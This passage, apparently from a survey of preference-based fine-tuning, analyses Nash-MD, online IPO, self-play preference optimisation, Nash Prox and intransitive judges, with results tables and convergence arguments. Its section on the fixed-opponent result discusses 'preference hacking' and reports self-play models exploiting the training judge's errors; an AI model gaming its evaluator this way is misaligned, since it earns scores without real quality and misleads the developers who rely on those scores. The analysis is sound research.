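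The bound is also loose at realistic settings. With the experiment's $\tau$ of 0.008 and 10,000 steps, it guarantees a KL divergence of at most 12.5. A policy that far from the equilibrium could give a typical equilibrium answer a probability about 270,000 times too low.

Last-iterate convergence is also possible without a mixed opponent. Ordinary mirror descent on the same game starts each update from the same mixture as Nash-MD but plays against the current policy. The general theory of such methods guarantees convergence only for the average of all the policies, because the current policy may circle the equilibrium. But Munos and colleagues cite a proof by Shani and colleagues that the KL penalty makes the current policy converge in this game, at a speed that depends on the probability of the reference policy's rarest answer. *RSPO* (2025) proves last-iterate convergence against the current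 policy for a broader class of penalties. Nash-MD's bound has the advantage of not depending on the rarest answer's probability, which can be extremely small for a language model.

### The version for language models

Nash-MD-PG, the version for neural networks, uses the policy gradient with a KL penalty and draws the anchor from a mixture with a constant weight:

$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}.$$

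Setting $\beta = 0$ gives self-play, and $\beta = 1$ gives a fixed opponent, the starting model. Computing this mixture over all possible texts is infeasible, so Munos and colleagues mix the two models' predictions for each token (a word or part of a word) and sample the anchor one token at a time. The resulting distribution differs slightly from the one in the theorem, and sampling from it requires running both models for every token.

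The constant $\beta$ also changes the policy that training converges to. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that if training converges, the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty, $\tau/(1-\beta)$. The policy itself is the best reply to that mixture and is not generally an equilibrium. At $\beta = 0.125$ the penalty is only 14 per cent stronger than $\tau$, so self-play and training against a lightly mixed opponent would converge to similar policies. Any large difference between them probably comes from how training approaches those policies.

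Munos and colleagues also tried Nash-EMA, in which the opponent's weights are an exponential moving average of the policy's past weights. The idea comes from fictitious play, a method in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Storing every past language model would take too much memory, so Nash-EMA keeps one averaged set of weights. Averaging networks' weights does not average their behaviour, though earlier work suggested that it might be a close enough approximation.

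### The experiment and its results

The task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The judge was a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. On held-out comparisons, it agreed with the human choice about 78 per cent of the time. The policy was a smaller model from the same T5X family, already fine-tuned to write summaries. Every run lasted 10,000 steps, and all the runs that used win probabilities shared the same settings, including $\tau = 0.008$. Munos and colleagues also trained a conventional RLHF baseline on a reward model, with $\tau = 0.05$.

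PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model that was not used in training, then compared every trained model with every other. Each figure below comes from 2,000 samples and has a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against starting model (%) | Against self-play model (%) | Against RLHF baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy ($\beta = 0$) | 98.3 | 50.0 | 48.9 |
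| Mixture, $\beta = 0.125$ | 98.2 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| Mixture, $\beta = 0.25$ | 98.9 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Mixture, $\beta = 0.375$ | 98.7 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Mixture, $\beta = 0.5$ | 98.5 | 49.9 | 50.1 |
| Mixture, $\beta = 0.625$ | 98.2 | 45.1 | 43.6 |
| Mixture, $\beta = 0.75$ | 96.5 | 31.0 | 28.4 |
| Starting model ($\beta = 1$) | 94.3 | 21.1 | 14.8 |
| Average of past weights, decay 0.999 | 97.0 | 44.5 | 46.8 |
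| Average of past weights, decay 0.9995 | 96.1 | 36.2 | 32.0 |

The fixed-opponent model was trained to beat the starting model but had the worst record against it, losing 5.7 per cent of their comparisons. The self-play model lost only 1.7 per cent of its comparisons with the starting model. When the two trained models were compared directly, the fixed-opponent model won only about a fifth of the time.

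Training against the averaged opponents also worked less well than self-play. A decay of 0.999 averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps and 0.9995 over roughly the last 2,000, and the longer average gave the weaker model. Munos and colleagues suspect that averaged weights poorly approximate a true mixture of past policies. Releasing the averaged weights instead of the final ones raised the longer-average model's win rate against the self-play model from 36.2 to 48.8 per cent, but made little difference with the shorter average.

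### Why the fixed opponent did badly against itself

Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking": the fixed-opponent model may have learned to exploit quirks in how the training judge compares answers with the starting model's. If so, the training judge should have rated the model highly and PaLM 2 should have rated it lower. But hacking doesn't explain the result, because the training judge also rated it below the self-play model. Under that judge, its win rate against the starting model was 93.3 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent for the self-play model, and it won only 8 per cent of direct comparisons with the self-play model, even fewer than under PaLM 2.

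The self-play model shows more sign of overfitting to the training judge. That judge preferred it to the RLHF baseline 74 per cent of the time, but PaLM 2 did so only 49 per cent of the time, so some of self-play's gain was evidently specific to the training judge. A moving opponent keeps the policy under pressure to improve, including by exploiting the judge's errors.

The KL penalty is another possible explanation. The fixed-opponent run maximised its win rate minus the penalty, so it might have ended with a lower win rate because it stayed closer to the starting model. At $\tau = 0.008$, though, the penalty is weak. If the judge always preferred the better of two answers and there were no ties, the closed-form optimum would beat the starting model 99.2 per cent of the time. Real judges' preferences are less clear-cut, and the best answers may be rare enough that the penalty for favouring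 them is substantial. But for the fixed-opponent model's 93.3 per cent to match or beat the self-play model's 98.1 per cent after subtracting the penalty, the self-play model's KL divergence from the starting model would have to be larger by at least $0.048/0.008 = 6$. This is possible, but Munos and colleagues do not report the divergences. According to their caption, the training judge's figures already include the penalty. If that is right, the self-play model did better on the fixed-opponent run's own objective, and the penalty can't be the explanation.

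More likely, saturation slowed the fixed-opponent run and training stopped before it could catch up. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope of the reward at a win rate of 94 per cent is less than a quarter of its maximum. The KL penalty doesn't weaken as the slope falls, so it makes up a growing share of each update. Self-play avoids this because the opponent improves whenever the policy does. The mixtures fit this explanation, since results worsened steadily as $\beta$ rose from 0.5 to 1 and the opponent came closer to the starting model. The averaged opponents also fit it, since the one that lagged further behind produced the weaker policy.

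The runs had equal length and shared settings, both of which would have made the problem worse. Training against a fixed opponent might need more steps, a higher learning rate or a weaker penalty than self-play. Munos and colleagues tried four values of $\tau$ but used the same one for every opponent in the comparison. A longer, separately tuned run at $\beta = 1$ would show how much of the deficit was due to slow training. Without one, the 21 per cent figure is good evidence that training against a weak fixed opponent is inefficient, but poor evidence of how good the policy could eventually become.

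*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) describes a similar case in a card game, comparing self-play with training only against Smart, a fixed, rule-following player. For an agent that learned the value of moves from the outcomes of whole games, self-play gave win rates about three percentage points higher in each of three tests, and the advantage apparently held even against Smart. The paper's explanation is that self-play provides weak opponents at first and stronger ones later, so the games keep exposing mistakes the agent still makes.

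### How much the mixture helped

The model trained against a mixture with $\beta = 0.125$ beat every other model in the table, according to both PaLM 2 and the training judge. Munos and colleagues conclude that values of $\beta$ from 0.125 to 0.375 work better than either extreme.

The evidence for a gain over self-play is weaker than the 59 per cent figure suggests. At $\beta = 0.25$ the gain almost disappears, and at 0.375 half of it returns. There's no obvious reason for the gain to dip at the middle value, so some of this is probably variation between training runs. The margin of error covers only the sampling of comparisons, not variation between runs, and picking the best of several mixtures after seeing the results favours one whose run happened to go well. The training judge also gave $\beta = 0.125$ a smaller advantage over self-play, at 54.7 per cent.

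Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show that the approach works in a practical setting, so they did not tune each method separately. They were not trying to show that one method was superior, which they say would have taken a larger evaluation. They suggest that the lack of separate tuning could explain why their results differ from those of Calandriello and colleagues, whose paper shares many authors with theirs.

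### Online IPO and the tuned comparison

Calandriello and colleagues started from IPO, which normally trains on a fixed dataset. Their online version draws both answers from the current policy and asks the judge to compare them. Apart from a constant, its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}{\pi(y')\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tau}\right)^2\right],$$

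where the gradient ignores the policy's effect on which answers it samples. For each pair, the loss asks the policy to shift its odds towards the preferred answer by an amount that depends on the judge's confidence. When preferences run in a circle, no policy can satisfy every pair. The least-squares compromise is to raise each answer's log-probability, relative to the reference policy, by its average win probability divided by $\tau$, plus a constant. Since the other answers also come from the current policy, training can only stop at the Nash equilibrium of the penalised game.

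Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average update in online IPO points in the same direction as the self-play update, so online IPO is a form of self-play even though it looks like supervised learning on pairs. Online IPO and Nash-MD-PG can still behave differently in practice, because online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both answers in each pair, while Nash-MD-PG adjusts only one and uses the other as a fixed reference. Adjusting both can make the updates less noisy, and the paper gives a condition under which it does.

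IPO-MD is the corresponding method with a mixed opponent. It draws both answers from the geometric mixture, so the policy learns from text it might not have generated itself. For any $\beta$, it can converge to the same policies as Nash-MD-PG, but by a different path.

The experiment again used a 770-million-parameter summariser and a 3-billion-parameter judge trained on TL;DR comparisons, but the articles to summarise came from a different dataset, XSum. Calandriello and colleagues trained for up to 30,000 steps and this time chose settings separately for each method, taking the checkpoint and settings that did best against a conventional RL baseline. They then repeated each method with three random seeds. PaLM 2 again evaluated the summaries.

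| Comparison | Win rate of the first method (%) | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO against IPO-MD | 51.5 | 2.4 |
| Online IPO against Nash-MD-PG | 62.1 | 3.0 |
| IPO-MD against Nash-MD-PG | 60.8 | 2.6 |
| Online IPO against the RL baseline | 79.1 | 1.2 |
| Nash-MD-PG against the RL baseline | 72.9 | 2.0 |

The first row best isolates the effect of the opponent, because the two methods share a loss, a learning rate and a value of $\tau$. With tuned settings, the mixture made no detectable difference, but at a learning rate below the best one, mixing usually improved IPO-MD's results. These results suggest that a mixed opponent mostly compensates for settings that don't suit self-play. That would also fit the larger gain Munos and colleagues found without tuning.

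The wins over Nash-MD-PG are weak evidence about the choice of opponent, because Online IPO differs from Nash-MD-PG in loss and learning rate as well as mixture, and neither study includes a separately tuned policy-gradient run at $\beta = 0$ or $\beta = 1$.

The equivalence with self-play may not describe the trained models well either. The best value of $\tau$ was 1.0 for online IPO and 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG. At the equilibrium for $\tau = 1$, the odds between any two answers could differ from the starting model's by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. Such a policy could beat the starting model at most about 62 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with beating a strong RL baseline 79 per cent of the time. Either the code uses a different scale for log-probabilities from the theory, or the best checkpoints were far from the equilibrium.

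### What became of the mixed opponent

Zhou and colleagues reworked Nash-MD to use an IPO-style loss and compared it with mirror descent against the current policy. They trained Gemma-2-2B on prompts about safety. The reworked Nash-MD won 52 to 54 per cent of the direct comparisons, depending on the checkpoints. The same judge was used for training and evaluation, so this small advantage may not hold with other judges. The implementation affected the results much more than the choice between these opponents. The reworked Nash-MD beat the starting model 73 per cent of the time, while Nash-MD-PG beat it only 55 per cent of the time and lost to every other method tested.

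Their own method, EGPO, takes a trial step against the current policy, then uses the resulting policy as the opponent for the real update, which starts from the original policy. Anticipating how the opponent will change reduces the tendency to circle. In theory, with exact updates, the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step, which is much faster than $O(1/T)$. EGPO beat the reworked Nash-MD in 53 to 56 per cent of comparisons, but each update requires two rounds of sampling and judging.

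Other work has kept the current policy as the opponent. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) does so without retraining the model. It samples answers from the reference policy, has a judge compare them in pairs, and repeatedly reweights each answer by how well it does against the current weighting. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game to more than two players. In its theoretical analysis, each update favours answers that do well against the current policy, and the guarantee covers only the average of the policies.

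Slow sampling is another reason to avoid mixtures. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, left Nash-MD out of their language-model tests because sampling from its mixture was too slow. They estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours with the available code. Their method, Nash Prox, plays against the current policy and adds a second KL penalty that pulls the policy towards a moving average of its past weights. The averaged model only has to assign probabilities to finished answers, which is much faster than generating text one token at a time.

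The second penalty also addresses a weakness in the theory of self-play. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that self-play converges for certain kinds of parameterised policy if the KL penalty is strong enough, because the best reply then changes only slowly as the policy changes. The proof fails when the penalty is weak, though it's unclear whether training must also fail. The extra penalty stabilises each stage of training without changing the method's target equilibrium.

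Gemma-3-4B was trained once with Nash Prox and once with online IPO, and a separate 27-billion-parameter Gemma model preferred the Nash Prox answers 56.3 per cent of the time. The main difference between the two methods was Nash Prox's extra KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an average of its past weights. Such an average therefore helped as a KL target, although using one as the opponent had produced weaker models in the earlier summarisation experiment.

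## Self-Play Preference Optimization: the current policy as its own opponent

If the developer removes the starting model from the opponent, the policy plays only against itself. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyzed what this achieves when preferences are circular. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), rewards each attempt at a task by the share of the policy's other attempts that it beats. They tested it on simulated robots, so the judge compares trajectories (full records of individual attempts). Their theory has no KL penalty, so it describes self-play when nothing keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

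### The minimax winner

SPO looks for a minimax winner, a policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

No policy can guarantee a win probability above 1/2, because the opponent could copy it. But a policy that guarantees 1/2 always exists, and it is a Nash equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty. The name "minimax winner" comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

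If one answer beats all the others, the minimax winner always gives that answer. When preferences are circular, it chooses randomly among several answers. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, A beats B with probability 0.7, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The minimax winner gives A and B with probability 5/12 each and C with probability 1/6, and every answer wins half its comparisons against this mixture.

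Training on a Bradley–Terry reward model can't produce this policy. If the model were fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, it would rank the answers by their average win rates against the other two, which are 0.65 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.35 for A. Training on those scores from an even starting mixture would make C more common than A, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. The minimax winner gives A two and a half times as often as C, because A is the only answer that beats B more often than not.

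Swamy and colleagues also consider mixing fairer. If half the raters prefer one answer and half prefer another, a small error in the reward model can make the policy give one answer almost every time, which leaves half the raters dissatisfied.

### Why one player can replace two

Earlier methods for finding a minimax winner trained two policies against each other. This takes twice the memory, and adversarial training of two neural networks is known to be unstable. Antisymmetry makes the second player unnecessary. Suppose both players start with the same policy and use the same learning algorithm. Each answer then earns the same reward for either player, so both make the same updates and their policies stay identical throughout training. A single policy playing against itself therefore gives the same result.

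The convergence guarantee depends on regret, which is how much more reward the best single fixed policy would have earned over $T$ rounds than the learner did. In self-play the learner earns exactly 1/2 per round, so

$$\text{Reg}(T) = \max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big).$$

A rival's mean win rate against $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ is its win rate against their average, $\bar\pi$. Dividing by $T$ therefore gives

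$$\max_\pi P(\pi \succ \bar\pi) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{Reg}(T)}{T}.$$

A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than $T$, so in the long run no rival can beat the average policy $\bar\pi$ by much. Swamy and colleagues prove that $\bar\pi$ is a $2\,\text{Reg}(T)/T$-approximate minimax winner. The factor of 2 comes from adding up what each of the two players could gain by switching policy.

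A standard no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights, which multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(\eta \times \text{reward})$ and rescales. With $n$ possible answers and a learning rate $\eta$ chosen to suit $T$, its regret is at most $\sqrt{T \ln n / 2}$. For three answers and 10,000 rounds, the best rival would beat the average policy at most 50.7 per cent of the time. The bound is much weaker for a language model, where $n$ counts every possible text. With answers of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit after 10,000 rounds is 74 per cent. The bound does not account for what a neural network learns about one answer from another, so real training may do far better.

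Self-play converges faster when one policy clearly beats all the others, because the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

To use the average policy, a developer would have to save every checkpoint and pick one at random for each response, which is impractical with large models. The practical version of SPO returns the single checkpoint that does best on validation data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the quality of any single checkpoint.

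### Training robots on comparisons

In theory, SPO compares each trajectory with fresh ones from the current policy. The practical version keeps a queue of the last $B$ trajectories and rewards a new one by the fraction of the queue it beats, so the opponent is a mixture of very recent policies. $B$ ranged from 10 to 1,000. With $B = 10$ and a judge that never declares a tie, only eleven different rewards are possible. SPO divides the reward equally among the steps of the trajectory.

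With the queue, SPO needs only one new trajectory per update. This works because every trajectory is an attempt at the same task. A language model gets a different prompt each time, and an answer to one prompt can't be used to judge an answer to another, so the model would have to write several answers to each prompt.

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a conventional reward model that kept learning from new comparisons during training. Both used the same reinforcement-learning algorithms, and a simulated judge made the comparisons.

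In the simplest tests, the judge preferred whichever trajectory had the higher true reward. This setup should favour a reward model, but SPO learned at least as fast. It also used fewer comparisons, about 1 million against 2.5 million, although Swamy and colleagues did not try to minimise comparisons for either method.

SPO was less robust to noise. When the judge's verdicts were flipped at random, SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. Flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of verdicts multiplies every gap in win probability by $1 - 2\varepsilon$ but doesn't change the order of the win probabilities, so the problem is the extra randomness in each reward. A reward model reduces this randomness by learning from many comparisons at once.

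Another judge compared whole trajectories, preferring more total reward as long as no more than $r_{\max}$ was earned in the last quarter. An agent that earned reward at a steady rate could get at most $4r_{\max}$ in total, so exceeding that required earning reward faster early on and then slowing down. Agents trained with SPO consistently exceeded $4r_{\max}$, while those trained with the reward model often struggled to. The reward model scored each step separately, which makes such a rule hard to represent. One that read whole trajectories might have done better, so this result is weaker evidence against reward models in general.

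The remaining tests used circular preferences. With three options and 50 million training steps, SPO's choices averaged over the whole run almost exactly matched the minimax winner for several versions of these preferences. The policy trained with the reward model typically ended up choosing a single option. In theory, updating the reward model more often might have helped by making it track the current policy, as SPO's reward does, but in practice this made training unstable.

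The most revealing test used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The judge preferred trajectories that ended farther from the centre, up to a radius of 10. It also had circular preferences over directions, with each direction losing to those up to 45 degrees ahead of it. By symmetry, the minimax winner should spread its finishing points evenly around the circle. SPO's agent did so only on average, because its preferred direction kept rotating over the 60 million training steps. At any moment, it favoured a direction that another policy could easily beat. The theorem does not strictly apply to this test, because the judge was not quite antisymmetric. When two trajectories both ended beyond the radius, each got full marks for distance against the other.

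### Going round in circles

The same behaviour appears with just three answers. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with certainty. The only equilibrium is the even mixture. If the current policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their win probabilities against it are

- A: $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.5$
- B: $0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.375$
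- C: $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.625$

C does best because it beats A, the most common answer. One step of multiplicative weights with $\eta = 1$ changes the policy to about (0.498, 0.220, 0.282). C's probability rises, and most of the increase comes from B.

The product of the three probabilities is largest at the even mixture, where it is 0.0370, and falls as the KL divergence from the even mixture to the policy grows. The step lowers the product from 0.0313 to 0.0309, so the policy has moved away from the equilibrium.

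This happens at every step, whatever the learning rate. The three rewards always add up to 3/2, so a step multiplies the product by

$$\frac{e^{3\eta/2}}{Z^3}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi)}.$$

The policy's average reward is 1/2. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so $Z \ge e^{\eta/2}$ and the product can't rise. The product falls unless the policy is already at the equilibrium or puts all its probability on one answer. The policy spirals outwards, staying near each answer for longer and longer before moving to the one that beats it.

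Smaller steps slow the outward drift. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the product stays constant and the policy follows a closed loop forever. On the loop through (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the probability of each answer oscillates between 0.19 and 0.50.

At the other extreme, the developer could train a full best response to the current policy each round. The policy would jump to C, then to B, then to A and back to C. Each new policy would always beat the previous one, so the results would look like rapid progress even though the policy repeats itself every three rounds.

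Averaging works in the first two cases. The average over a closed loop is the even mixture, and the average policy from multiplicative weights approaches it if the learning rate is small enough for the length of training. Full best responses also average to the even mixture here, but only because the example is symmetric. In the earlier example, where A beats B with probability 0.7, they would still play each answer a third of the time on average, and B would beat that average policy with probability 0.6. Always playing the best response to the latest policy is not a no-regret algorithm, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

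### Making the current policy settle

The table shows how three changes to the update affect the same first step, again with $\eta = 1$.

| Update from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | New policy (A, B, C) | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplicative weights | 0.498, 0.220, 0.282 | 0.0309 |
| With a KL penalty, $\tau = 0.1$, towards the even mixture | 0.481, 0.227, 0.292 | 0.0319 |
| Extragradient | 0.486, 0.225, 0.288 | 0.0316 |
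| Exact proximal-point step | 0.487, 0.227, 0.286 | 0.0316 |

All three raise the product above its starting value of 0.0313, so they move the policy towards the equilibrium.

**The KL penalty** pulls the policy inwards at each step. Whether this outweighs the outward drift depends on the step size. Chen and colleagues analysed repeated rounds of IPO on a circle in which each answer beats the next with probability $1/2 + a$. With an even mixture as the reference policy, their result implies that the policy keeps oscillating if

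$$(1 - \eta\tau)^2 + \frac{\eta^2 a^2}{3} > 1.$$

When each answer wins with certainty, $a = 1/2$. At a learning rate of 1, the policy then settles near the equilibrium only if $\tau$ is above about 0.043. At Munos and colleagues' $\tau$ of 0.008, the learning rate must be below about 0.19.

Training to the optimum in each round corresponds to $\eta = 1/\tau$. The policy then oscillates if $\tau$ is below 0.29, which includes nearly all the settings that language-model developers use. A developer who is worried about oscillation should therefore make many small updates and refresh the opponent after each one, instead of finishing a long training run before changing the opponent.

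Chen and colleagues tested their theory in simulations using human ratings of language-model answers from the HelpSteer dataset. They compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, which produced 118 sets of four answers with circular preferences. In these sets, larger steps and a reference policy that followed the current policy both increased the oscillation. In another 4,924 sets, the preferences had a strong, consistent order, and the same settings pushed nearly all the probability onto one answer. If most prompts resemble this second group, aggressive self-play is more likely to make a model repetitive than to make it oscillate.

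A KL penalty also pulls the equilibrium towards the reference policy. A weaker penalty reduces this bias but slows convergence. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the fastest guarantees of this kind hold only for the final policy and require choosing the penalty in advance to suit the number of steps.

**Extragradient methods**, such as EGPO, take a trial step and use the resulting policy as the opponent for the real step. In the example, the trial step makes C more common, which slightly raises B's reward and lowers A's, enough to turn the policy inwards. Optimistic methods get a similar effect with less computation by counting the latest rewards twice, as a forecast of the next ones.

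In zero-sum games, extragradient and optimistic versions of gradient descent bring the current policy to equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, and accelerated versions achieve $1/T$. The average policy of optimistic multiplicative weights converges quickly, but Cai and colleagues cite a proof that its current policy can take arbitrarily long to converge. Neural networks add further difficulties, and EGPO did not stabilise training in Tiapkin and colleagues' tests on an artificial game with circular preferences.

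**Proximal-point training** evaluates each answer against the policy that the step will produce. This reverses the earlier inequality, so the product can only rise. That policy is not known in advance, so each step is itself a small game, with an extra KL penalty towards the previous step's result. Extragradient methods approximate this with a single trial step.

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the current policy converges even when each of these games is solved only approximately. If the extra penalty is $s$ times as strong as the ordinary one, each stage divides the KL divergence from the equilibrium by at least $1 + 1/(2s)$, down to a floor set by the errors in solving each game. With $s = 10$, cutting the divergence to a tenth takes at most 48 stages. The floor is proportional to $1/\tau^2$, so the same errors produce a much higher floor when the ordinary penalty is weak.

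Nash Prox, the practical version of the method, replaces the separate stages with its moving-average KL target. In the artificial game, it came closer to the equilibrium than online IPO, Nash-MD, EGPO and online direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers under the Bradley–Terry assumption, and its online version draws those pairs from the current policy. Online DPO diverged in this game, as expected when preferences have no consistent order.

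With real language models, the differences were smaller. The table adds online DPO and the fine-tuned starting model to the earlier comparison between Nash Prox and online IPO.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model (%) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nash Prox against the starting model | 94.3 | 1.0 |
| Nash Prox against online DPO | 53.4 | 1.7 |
| Nash Prox against online IPO | 56.3 | 1.7 |
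| Online DPO against online IPO | 52.8 | 1.7 |

The margins are 99.9 per cent confidence intervals, but they don't cover variation between training runs. Online DPO beat online IPO even though only IPO is designed to handle circular preferences, so such preferences were probably not a major obstacle in this training. If so, Nash Prox's advantage may come more from the stability gained by staying close to an average of past weights.

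**Playing the average** is the approach of Cai and colleagues. Their reduction turns any algorithm whose average policy converges into one whose current policy converges. The algorithm runs in the background and produces policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ as usual, but the player always plays their running average. The background algorithm needs the rewards against $\pi_t$, which the player never faces alone. Because win probabilities are linear in the opponent's policy, the player can recover them:

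$$P(y \succ \pi_t) = t\,P(y \succ \bar\pi_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} P(y \succ \pi_k).$$

In the three-answer example, the second background policy is (0.498, 0.220, 0.282), and the player faces the average of this policy and the first, (0.499, 0.235, 0.266). A wins against this average with probability 0.484. Doubling that and subtracting A's first-round win probability of 0.5 gives 0.469, A's win probability against the second policy.

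Applying the reduction to optimistic multiplicative weights with $n$ answers brings the current policy within about $\log n / T$ of the equilibrium after $T$ steps. The guarantee holds at every step, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop.

The reduction seems hard to use with language models. The average has to be a true mixture of policies, and averaging their weights doesn't produce one. The formula also multiplies any error in the measured win probability by $t$, so an error of 0.01 can become 10 by the thousandth step. When players see only the outcome of each game, Cai and colleagues' method plays the $t$-th policy for a number of rounds proportional to $t^4$, and the guarantee weakens to about $T^{-1/5}$. At that rate, halving the distance to equilibrium takes 32 times as many rounds. The proof also requires rewards to be linear in the player's own policy,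 which rules out a KL penalty.

### How intransitive are real judges?

These remedies matter only if judges are intransitive in ways that affect training. In recent measurements, the rate of intransitivity for good judges was a few per cent, but it varied widely between judges and tasks.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models compare eight systems' summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, between 0.8 and 4.1 per cent of trios were circular (A beat B, B beat C and C beat A), depending on the judge. Because each document had 56 trios, between a third and a half of the documents still had at least one circular trio. For one document, 30 per cent of one judge's trios were circular. Llama-3.1-70B judging fluency had the highest share of documents with a circular trio, at two-thirds.

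*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2.0 per cent for GPT-4o on another dataset, and finds that the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B is more intransitive.

Xu and colleagues found that averaging over both orders of the answers reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitive verdicts by 17 to 44 per cent compared with choosing an order at random. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it more intransitive. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports the same effect, even though reasoning made the judge more accurate.

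These rates probably overstate the danger to training, because many cycles are just noise, and self-play cycles only if the true win probabilities do. A judge that tosses a coin for each pair in a trio will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, although every true win probability is 1/2. Gupta and Kumar found that removing cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones, which suggests that much of the intransitivity was noise.

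Xu and colleagues still found circular preferences among prompts where the order of the answers never changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a stricter condition, that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then the preference for A over C should be at least as strong as either of the other two. Every model tested broke this rule more often than random noise around a single ranking could explain. However, the tests measured the models' own choices in situations such as moral dilemmas, and their judgments of answer quality may be different.

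Even a real circle may do little harm. If each answer beats the next with probability 0.55, then $a = 0.05$, and at $\tau = 0.008$ the policy settles for any learning rate below about 18. Without a KL penalty, the policy would take about 4,400 steps to go around the circle once at a learning rate of 0.05. Over those steps, a steady lead of 0.1 in win probability would multiply an answer's odds by about 3 billion, so ordinary differences in quality would largely determine the outcome long before the policy completed the circle. Circles among bad answers would disappear as the policy stopped giving those answers. If the best answers formed a weak circle, none of them would lose to another more than 55 per cent of the time.

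The risk is greater when the judge is confident, and Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo usually still had a clear preference after they averaged its judgments over both orders of the responses. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, and there is no obvious reason why circular preferences on different prompts would push those weights in the same direction.

There is no known documented case of this kind of cycling in real language-model training. The best evidence that a neural network can cycle in practice is still the Ant robot, whose judge was designed to cause cycling. Cycling could have gone unnoticed in language models, because developers usually measure progress against one fixed model, and each policy in a cycle might do equally well against it. A developer could check by having checkpoints play one another. If a late checkpoint beats a middle one and the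 middle one beats an early one, but the early one beats the late one, training has probably cycled.

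## Writing-Zero and ArenaRL: opponents drawn from the same batch of answers

Self-play needs at least two answers to every prompt, and GRPO already generates several. A developer who uses GRPO can therefore use the answers in each group as one another's opponents, without generating more. On average, an answer's reward is then its win probability against the current policy, so this is a form of self-play and can cycle in the same way. Judging the pairs still costs money, and a group of $G$ answers contains $G(G-1)/2$ of them, which is 28 for a group of eight and 120 for a group of sixteen. Two Alibaba systems, Writing-Zero and ArenaRL, try to use fewer comparisons.

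### One random answer as the anchor

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models for creative writing, mostly in Chinese, with an algorithm called bootstrapped relative policy optimisation (BRPO). The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and BRPO picks one of them at random as the anchor. The judge is a language model that writes a critique of two answers and then scores each out of ten. An answer gets +1 if it outscores the anchor and −1 otherwise. BRPO uses these values as advantages, without group normalisation. Because each answer is compared only with the anchor, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the group size instead of its square, as *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out.

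Jia and colleagues argue that BRPO needs no normalisation because the expected advantage is zero. If A beats B, A gets +1 when B is the anchor and B gets −1 when A is the anchor. These two draws are equally likely, so the two rewards cancel on average. However, the expected advantage is not exactly zero, because a tie counts as a loss. In a variant where the judge votes twice, an answer has to win both votes, so two equally good answers would each average about −0.5. Such a shift makes the updates noisier but does not change their average direction.

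Advantages that average zero over many draws can still be far off in a single group. If BRPO draws the best answer as the anchor, all the others get −1, and training makes even the second-best answer less likely. If it draws the worst, all the others get +1. These errors cancel out over many draws, since an answer's average advantage over all possible anchors depends only on how many of the other answers it beats. But they add noise, and Jia and colleagues also worry that the policy could overfit to superficial features of an unusual anchor.

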